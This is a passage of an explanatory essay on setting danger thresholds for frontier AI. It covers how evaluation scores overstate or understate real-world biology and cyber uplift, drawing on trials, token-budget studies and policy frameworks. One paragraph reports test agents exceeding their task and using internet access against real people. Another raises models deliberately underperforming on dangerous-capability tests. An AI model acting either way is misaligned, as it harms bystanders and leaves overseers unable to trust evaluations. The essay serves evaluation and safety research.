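# Setting danger thresholds for AI models when test scores may be too high or too low

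## Danger thresholds and the two ways a test score can mislead

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. A capability threshold, or danger limit, is the level of real-world ability at which a company or regulator judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. Several of these companies have written down their thresholds ahead of the tests. Nobody can observe real-world ability directly before people start using a model, so the decision to strengthen safeguards rests on test scores, which can be too high or too low.

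OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical policy of this kind. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor use, or limit access to people it trusts. The "Critical" threshold is for abilities that open up a new kind of threat. At this level, safeguards must also work during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified good enough ones. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at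 this level, because of its cyber abilities (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

People ultimately worry about risk, the likelihood and severity of harm, which depends not only on a model's ability but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. The limit could therefore be set on risk itself, as it is in other industries. US aviation guidance, for example, puts the acceptable probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a possible AI counterpart, under which a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

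They consider such risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but much harder to apply. AI has caused few incidents from which anyone could calculate a rate, and the feared events are rare and extreme. The relevant knowledge also sits in different places: companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a division of labor. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then uses a risk model, a map of the paths from a model's abilities to harm, to work out the level of ability at which risk would exceed that amount. Day-to-day decisions rely mainly on the resulting capability threshold. (The computing power that went into training a model is easier still to measure, but such a poor stand-in for risk that they would use it only as a first filter.)

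This translation can go wrong. In 2024, companies seemed to ask mostly whether an ability *could* lead to a catastrophe, and much less how likely that was, which Koessler and colleagues thought could make the thresholds too strict. Even a perfect test would not correct this mistake about where danger begins, and measurement errors are a further problem.

### From a threat to a score

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses a cybersecurity example to show the steps between a worry and a test. An official has to decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the next year and about sites within one jurisdiction, which rules out some scenarios. For example, a state without nuclear plants doesn't need to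 consider attacks on them.

Suppose the official is concerned only with insiders, developers who work at these sites. They can already program, they know the infrastructure, and they have little need to scout the target from outside, so testing an AI system for those skills would be a poor measure of the danger. They probably can't move between machines on the network while running malicious code. This is the critical capability, because it would let an insider with a grudge carry out an attack. Gekker and colleagues set an illustrative threshold at which the AI system can write code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. They want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because arguing about what counts as dangerous is much worse once the results are in.

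Testers can't attack a working power station, so they build a proxy task, a safe stand-in such as a mock network with ordinary security software on it. The gap between stand-in and reality is wider in biology, since it would be unethical to have volunteers make a pathogen. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI helps people do harm, accepts proxy tasks as unavoidable but warns that performance on them does not always predict what happens outside the laboratory. It proposes checking each proxy against other, similar tasks, and suggests as an example that the proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on them. That standard is low, since a proxy could meet it and leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Even then, the proxy would not have been checked against the dangerous task itself.

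The decision-maker chooses a cutoff, the score on the proxy tasks at which to act. The cutoff need not equal the danger limit, which is a claim about what people could do with a model in the world. A decision-maker who suspects that the test understates ability will want to act at a score below the limit, while one who suspects that it overstates ability can let the score go higher. OpenAI separates the two in its own procedure. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee then weighs these results with other evidence and can order a deeper investigation before it makes a recommendation.

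### Bias and noise

The relation between a score and the truth fits in one line:

score = true ability + bias + noise

True ability here means what people could really do with the model, expressed on the test's scale so that it can be compared with the score and the danger limit. Bias is the average score over repeated tests minus true ability, so it is positive when the test overstates ability and negative when the test understates it. Ignoring noise, a model that scores 46 has a true ability of 40 if the test's bias is +6, and 52 if the bias is −6. Noise is the random variation between repeated runs of the same test, which arises because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

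Averaging more runs reduces noise. If the runs are independent and the scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = 3, that is 1 for nine runs and 0.3 for a hundred. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because bias is the same in every run. As the number of runs grows, the average approaches true ability plus bias, so even a very precise estimate is still off by the bias. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, similarly notes that a reliable test, one that returns the same score repeatedly, can still systematically miss part of what it should measure.

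Researchers often don't report even the noise in test scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and found that only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Better statistics would help with this, but an error bar usually covers only chance variation, so a narrow one doesn't mean the score is close to the truth.

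The choice of tasks is also a source of bias, at least when the tester reuses the same ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. The model should score about the same on further questions from that set, but the 60% carries over to real attacks only if the set resembles the problems attackers work on.

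Several sources of bias can affect a single test, and they can push its score in opposite directions at once. Gekker and colleagues describe a task in which a model must find a flaw in a piece of code and use it to obtain hidden information. If the flaw was in the model's training data, the model may simply remember the solution, which makes it look better at research than it is. The tester can cut off internet access so that the model cannot look up the answer, but a real attacker has the internet, so the test may then understate what the model could do in that attacker's hands. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in general. Developers can optimize a model for any task precise enough to grade automatically, which inflates scores, while an agent that could do the real job may fail the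 test because of an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA.

The bias in the equation is the sum of all these effects. If neat, self-contained tasks add 8 points to a score and weak elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability) takes away 5, the bias is +3. If the figures are 5 and 8 instead, it is −3. Even a tester who is certain that both effects exist must know which is larger to tell whether the bias is positive or negative. The tester can't work this out from the score alone, since a score of 46 could be a true ability of 40 with a bias of +6 or a true ability of 52 with a bias of −6.

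The common claim that such tests give only a lower bound on ability applies to tasks like those in the test, so it doesn't rule out positive bias when the score is used to estimate real-world ability. Barnett and Thiergart make this claim, and OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation the same way. Someone with better tools or more patience might get more out of the model on those tasks, but Barnett and Thiergart write that it is unclear whether success on them carries over to the world. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes internal validity, which is whether a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure, from external validity, which is whether that ability extends to real use. The lower-bound argument addresses internal validity but not external validity.

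Estimating the bias would require a measure of true ability from outside the test. This is possible but expensive for harmless work. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, though they concede that a single trial is little evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Nobody can run the equivalent trial for dangerous work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the step from test results to real-world behavior and harm as an unsolved problem.

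### The two errors and what they cost

A decision-maker who acts on a biased score can make two kinds of error. A missed danger occurs when they don't impose safeguards on a model whose true ability is above the danger limit. A false alarm occurs when they impose safeguards on a model whose true ability is below it.

If a test misses a danger, the harm that safeguards would have prevented can occur. OpenAI's policy concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A false alarm does less harm, but the precautions it triggers can still be disruptive. OpenAI's response to Astra shows how disruptive, although the company concluded that the model really was at the Critical level. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident and early signs that Astra might be at that level, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models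 for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computation for monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. The company also acknowledged that limits on Astra's cyber abilities would block some legitimate work by defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These measures would have been just as disruptive if Astra had fallen short of the Critical level. Gekker and colleagues add that after an overly strict test, people may not believe the next warning.

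The loss ratio K is how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm of the same size. K is a value judgment that testing can't settle, so two officials could agree on everything about a test and still want different cutoffs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, notes that people differ in which of the two errors they are more willing to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to leave a larger safety margin for more serious and irreversible harms, which amounts to a higher K for deaths than for injuries.

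### A running example

We can use an invented case to compare rules for setting the cutoff. A regulator has tested a model and must decide whether to require safeguards.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Danger limit | 50 |
| Test score | 46 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 3 |
| Bias | anywhere from −10 to +10 |
| True ability, noise aside | between 36 and 56 |
| Cost of a missed danger | K for each point above the limit |
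| Cost of a false alarm | 1 for each point below the limit |
| Loss ratio K | 1 or 10 |

If the test can overstate or understate ability by up to 10 points, a model that scores 46 has a true ability between 36 (46 − 10) and 56 (46 + 10). The score is 4 points below the limit of 50, but the model is above the limit if the test understates its ability by more than 4 points.

A wrong decision causes a loss that depends on how far the model's true ability is from the limit, while a right decision causes none. If true ability is 53 and the regulator requires nothing, the loss is 3K, which is 3 when K is 1 and 30 when K is 10. If true ability is 44 and the regulator requires safeguards, the loss is 6.

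The example assumes that harm rises in a straight line, which keeps the arithmetic simple, but real regulators do not always see harm that way. The Dutch nuclear rules that Koessler and colleagues cite allow a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a one in ten million chance of one that kills 100, so an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times rarer. A regulator who weighed harm this way would count a model far above the danger limit as worse than the example does.

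## Why test scores overstate what people can do with a model

If the regulator's test overstates ability, the model that scored 46 is further below the danger limit than it looks. There are good reasons to expect tests to overstate ability. They leave out much of what makes real work hard, and in several experiments in which people used AI models for real work, the people gained less than the models' scores suggested.

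### What tests leave out

A computer can grade a task only if the task has a clear starting point, all the relevant information and a result that a program can check. Real work rarely comes in this form, and much of its difficulty lies in noticing what matters. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this ability with 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent receives the records that a laboratory had when it needed to choose its next experiment, with no indication of which ones are important, and must commit to a next step. Reilly and colleagues grade the answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

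The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When they got a one-sentence hint, it turned out that they had the necessary knowledge. An ordinary exam question contains a hint of this kind just by asking about the thing that matters. (The 41% may be a little harsh, since the laboratory's own choice need not have been the only good one.)

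Written questions also don't test whether people can do the physical work or get the materials. A model can explain how to keep cells alive without anyone having to do it or buy the equipment. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for limits that all AI companies would share, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that most biology tests cover the early stages of an attack, where the main obstacle is information. There are no agreed tests for some of the later stages, where the obstacles are mostly physical or a matter of experience.

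Tests also leave out the person using the model. Experts usually write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to spot a wrong answer. This happens outside biology as well. Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but a randomized trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the models may not help ordinary people make better health decisions.

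A model can also score much higher on a test by remembering answers from training. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions were in the training data. If the model answers all 20 from memory and gets 40% of the other 80 right, it scores 52%, a bias of +12 points over its success rate on new questions. Testers can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them private. Reilly and colleagues used laboratory data that a model is unlikely to recall from the open internet.

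### When every step must succeed

Many dangerous projects consist of a series of steps, and failure at any one of them ends the attempt. If there are k steps, the chance of completing the whole chain is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of succeeding at that step, given success at all the earlier ones. A model that helps a lot with one step may then do little for the whole. In this invented example, the model raises the chance of success at the first of five steps from 0.5 to 0.9, but the last step stays at 0.02:

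| | Step 1 | Steps 2, 3 and 4 (each) | Step 5 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| With the model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.9% |

A test of the first step alone would show a jump of 40 percentage points, while the chance of completing the project would rise by less than half a point. Even if the model made the first four steps certain, the overall chance could not exceed 2%, because the last step would still have only a 2% chance of success. Raising that chance to 20% would multiply the overall chance by ten, but a test of the first step would not detect this improvement.

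Multiplying the chances of the steps together doesn't shrink the relative gain, which weakens the argument. The chance of completing the first step grows 1.8-fold, and so does the chance of completing the whole chain. If a thousand people a year made the attempt, the expected number of successes would rise from about five to about nine. The low overall probability is therefore reassuring only if few people try or if each success does limited harm.

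Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to biological weapons and conclude that even very large gains at the stages that depend on information may do little to raise overall success while the physical stages remain very hard. They don't treat this as permanent, because automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design are already lowering the physical barriers. The formula also understates the danger if an attacker has more than one way to complete a step.

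Models can get better at the steps of a long task before any of them can complete it, as happened in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Anterola and colleagues use for their cyber threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 steps over 15 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, three months later, averaged 16 over 10 attempts. Neither finished the attack. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, and GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between those two completion rates could be chance. Counting only completed attacks would have shown no improvement until April, even though the average number of steps was already rising. But using that average alone would have overrated the earlier models as attackers, because they never finished.

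### The laboratory trial

The best test of whether high biology scores carry over to the laboratory is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

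The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the core: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Together they stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three as their primary outcome. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2% of their group), as did five people without them (6.6%). The table gives this result and the results for each task. A risk ratio above 1 means the group with AI models did better.

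| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring liquids accurately | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
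| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the trial is poor evidence that the models made no difference. The interval for the primary outcome includes both a cut in success to about a quarter and a rise of more than two and a half times. The core tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

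Other results point to a modest benefit. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI models succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without, a significant difference. People with models also got further through each task, with higher completion at 21 of 22 steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome, but it makes better use of the data.

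The trial also shows that the multiplication formula can give estimates that are too low when it is applied to average success rates. Multiplying the three core success rates for the group with AI models gives about 2%, but 5.2% of that group completed all three tasks. For the internet group, the product is about 1.2%, but the actual figure was 6.6%. A risk model that multiplied these averages would have been too low by a factor of between two and six. This is probably because people who did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus.

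### Comparison with written tests

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, did better than 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. One of the trial's co-authors works at METR. Experts and practiced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

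Novices gain a lot from AI models on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Accuracy was 5% with only the internet and 17% with AI models. On several of the sets, novices with AI models did better than trained experts, according to Scale AI, the company that ran the study with outside researchers. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, objects that 17% is still a low level of competence. That is a fair point about how capable the novices became, but their gain was still much larger than the best estimate from the laboratory study. The two studies used different tasks and models, so hands-on work may not explain the whole difference.

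Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between results on written tests and in their own trial. The tests may miss what is hard about laboratory work, especially for a novice who can't judge the quality of an answer. The participants may also not have used the models effectively, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching.

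### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

Many readers took the result as evidence that novices fail because they lack hands-on skill, even when a model gives them all the right information. The DNA task seemed to support this. Of the 77 people with AI models, 60 requested materials and 56 of those appeared to have asked for the correct ones, yet only 12 succeeded. It looked as if 44 people had the right plan but couldn't carry it out.

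*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 had chosen the wrong pieces and another four had chosen an unsuitable method. Twenty-nine people had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded.

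The success rate among people who could have succeeded was therefore 41%, not the 21% from the original count. Choosing the pieces is purely a computer task, and mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice about it. They also handled poorly written questions badly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, and expect future trials to find larger gains.

This suggests that hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier, though it still seems to have been one, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. We don't know how the other 31 would have done with good advice. The people who chose a workable plan may have been more careful or more able, in which case their 41% success rate is too high an estimate for the rest. But if all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, or 32%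 of the group instead of 16%. Under the multiplication formula, doubling the success rate at one step doubles the rate for the whole chain if nothing else changes, so the completion rate for all three core tasks would rise from about 5% to about 10%.

How to correct a test score depends on why people failed when using the model. If they lacked practice, a better model might not help them much, and its score would still overstate what they can do. But if the model gave bad advice, the next model can remove that part of the overstatement even if users are no more skilled.

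Hands-on skill may be a weaker defense than it sounds. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue that "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, covers very different things. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. They note that thousands of high-school students learn laboratory skills each year. The trial partly supports their argument, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the organizers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. But high-school students usually have teachers, whereas the trial's participants had none, and more than nine in ten of them failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

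### The evidence from software

Researchers can study software work more directly, because programmers can do their real jobs without endangering anyone. In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's summary.

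Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (interval roughly 2% to 40% longer), yet they believed it had sped them up. Users' impressions are therefore a poor substitute for measurement, including in safety assessments that rely on asking people whether a model helped. The slowdown itself is weaker evidence about danger, because these developers were experts working on code they knew very well, which left the model less to add. An attacker with no experience, facing an unfamiliar system, might gain much more.

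METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but the experiment largely broke down. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. Some headlines still reported an 18% productivity boost, which *METR’s developer productivity research (2026)*, a blog post about the follow-up, calls a misreading. The figure comes from the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and its interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample, and 12% on the tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit.

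METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The direction of the change seems more certain than any of the numbers.

Code can also pass automated tests and still not be good enough for a project to accept. Tests check whether the program behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to include. A project's maintainers also care whether they can read the code, whether it fits the rest of the program, and whether it breaks something the tests don't cover. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed the tests of a well-known coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The agents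 dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. The result therefore measures how far the score overstates finished work, not the most the agents could do.

Whether this gap matters for safety depends on the task. Maintainers reject code for being hard to read or maintain, but an attacker only needs a program to work once. A correction based on ordinary software work could therefore lower test scores too much when the task is a cyberattack.

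### How large the overstatement is and how long it lasts

These studies don't give regulators a single correction to apply to test scores, because some measure how a model does on an exam, others how much faster people work, and others how many people finish a task. Even within biology, "better than 94% of virologists" and "1.42 times the success rate" are not on the same scale. The comparison with forecasts is more useful, because the forecasters knew how well the models did on written tests and had to predict the same outcome that the trial measured. They expected success to rise 2.25-fold, but the trial's best estimate for a typical task was 1.42-fold, and it found no sign of a gain for the core tasks together. However, the interval around 1.42 includes the forecast, so the forecasters may have been less wrong than they seemed.

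Any measured gap also goes out of date quickly. According to Anterola and colleagues, scores on the written virology test rose from about 30% for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to about 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, while experts score about 22%. The laboratory trial covers only models from mid-2025, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. METR notes that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too little time for a trial of this kind. The post therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster written tests against them. The trial cost $1.9 million, within the range for major biology benchmarks, so the main obstacle is finding people who can run one.

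Even if a regulator runs trials twice a year, its correction might be outdated. Suppose a trial shows that a test overstates one model's ability by 8 points. The next model scores 56, so the regulator subtracts 8 and gets 48, just below the danger limit of 50. But if the new model gives novices better advice and the overstatement has shrunk to 3 points, its true ability is 53, and the regulator has missed that it is over the limit.

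## Why test scores understate what a model can do

Testers see only what a model does under the conditions they set. The same model may do more with a larger budget, better tools or a better method, so the model that scored 46 in the running example may already be past the danger limit.

### A simulated attack at different budgets

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent working on a long task uses tokens as it plans, runs commands and reads the results, and testers usually stop it after a set number. If the agent fails, it may lack the ability to do the task, or it may have run out of tokens.

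The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the budget affects scores on the 32-step attack that Anterola and colleagues use for their cyber threshold. The attack takes place in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". An agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to take over all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent's score is the number of steps it completes.

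Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*, ran agents on this network with different token budgets. Success rose steadily with the budget and showed no sign of a plateau. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Even the scores at the largest budget therefore probably understated what the agents could do.

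In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 6 completions in 10 attempts mentioned earlier came from a newer version of the same model. A score can therefore go out of date even when no new model is announced. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish the attack.

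Later data complicate the finding that there is no plateau. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stalled early, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had leveled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

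### Why every score is a score at a budget

On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, success rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If safeguards were required at a score of 20%, this model would score about 17% with 10 million tokens and about 23% with 20 million, so the tester's choice of budget would decide whether it needed them.

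Safety decisions should be based on the number of tokens an attacker could use, and even a large number can be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that made much less progress.

Testers sometimes have a good reason to use a small budget anyway. To track progress over time, AISI estimates the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because without the limit, the newest models solve nearly everything and AISI can't calculate the estimate. AISI's estimate for the most advanced models is roughly 2 hours with this limit and 14 hours at 50 million tokens. The 2-hour figure is useful for comparing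 models, but it would be a bad guide to what a determined attacker could do.

Extra tokens don't help equally with every kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that testers usually allow with much larger ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
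| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the command-line and software tests are small partly because testers already allow large token budgets there. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

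Newer models also tend to gain more from a large budget than older ones. AISI writes that until November 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because agents got stuck and stayed stuck. Recent models can make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. A tester who keeps the old limit will therefore miss more of a new model's ability than of its predecessor's.

### Missing tools and too few attempts

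The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get in breaking into a live company network. It gave them no supporting software, to see what each could do alone, and only Claude Mythos finished. But Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the 15th-place model matched Claude Mythos when the firm gave it a cheap program for carrying out attacks. Attackers can also combine models, which tests that start each model from scratch don't capture. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model building on another model's progress, which saved time and money.

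Making a test safer can make it less realistic. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests. In August 2026 it reported that agents had gone beyond their task and used this access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and has since resumed most testing with tighter controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These controls seem clearly right, but an attacker's agent won't have the same restrictions.

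Testers who allow only one attempt can also miss much of what a model can do. Letting models submit further answers raised success rates on all five tests in the table by 6 to 17 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed budget into ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath.

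More attempts help an attacker only if someone can tell which one worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra attempts raised the score by 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they didn't. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, but a novice in a laboratory may not know which of ten answers is right. A score based on the best of ten could therefore overstate how much the model would help the novice.

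### Refusals, extra training and later discoveries

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a failure in a test of ability. If a model would succeed at 60% of tasks but refuses 30% of them at random, it scores 42%. The effect can be much smaller in practice. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

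Testing a model with its refusals left on makes sense if a company wants to know what the public can do with the finished product. But if the company is still deciding whether the model needs safeguards, the results already depend on the safeguards in question. Such a test is also a poor guide to what people can do with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, because users can often train the refusals away.

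An attacker with a copy of the model could also train it further on the dangerous task, which testers often don't do. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, and thinks this made its results slightly too low. There is no standard figure for how much further training improves a model's performance. The training requires examples, so Barnett and Thiergart expect it to work for known kinds of security flaw but not for kinds that humans haven't discovered.

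People can also discover better ways to use a model after its release. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first could exploit only 5% of one common type of flaw in a cybersecurity benchmark. After another team built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. This is an extreme case, but steady improvements with an unchanged model are common. A company that learns of such a method can restrict a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

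### Models that recognize a test

A model might recognize that it is being tested and perform differently. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. They don't estimate how common this would be or how much it would lower scores.

If a model deliberately underperforms on tests, the resulting bias would be unusually hard to correct, because even a larger testing budget might not reveal the hidden ability. Further training may bring it out, but only on tasks for which testers have examples.

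How much an understated score matters depends on the threat. To assess misuse, testers need to get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could. If the concern is an AI system acting on its own, nobody needs to draw the ability out, so testers have to find the model's real limit. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, think testers might be able to match attackers if testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They see no clear way to justify a claim that testers have found the model's real limit.

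### When any of several routes will do

Even if testers get the most out of a model on their chosen task, an attacker may have other ways to reach the same goal. Alternatives raise the chance of success, whereas a chain of necessary steps lowers it. If any one of k routes is enough and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

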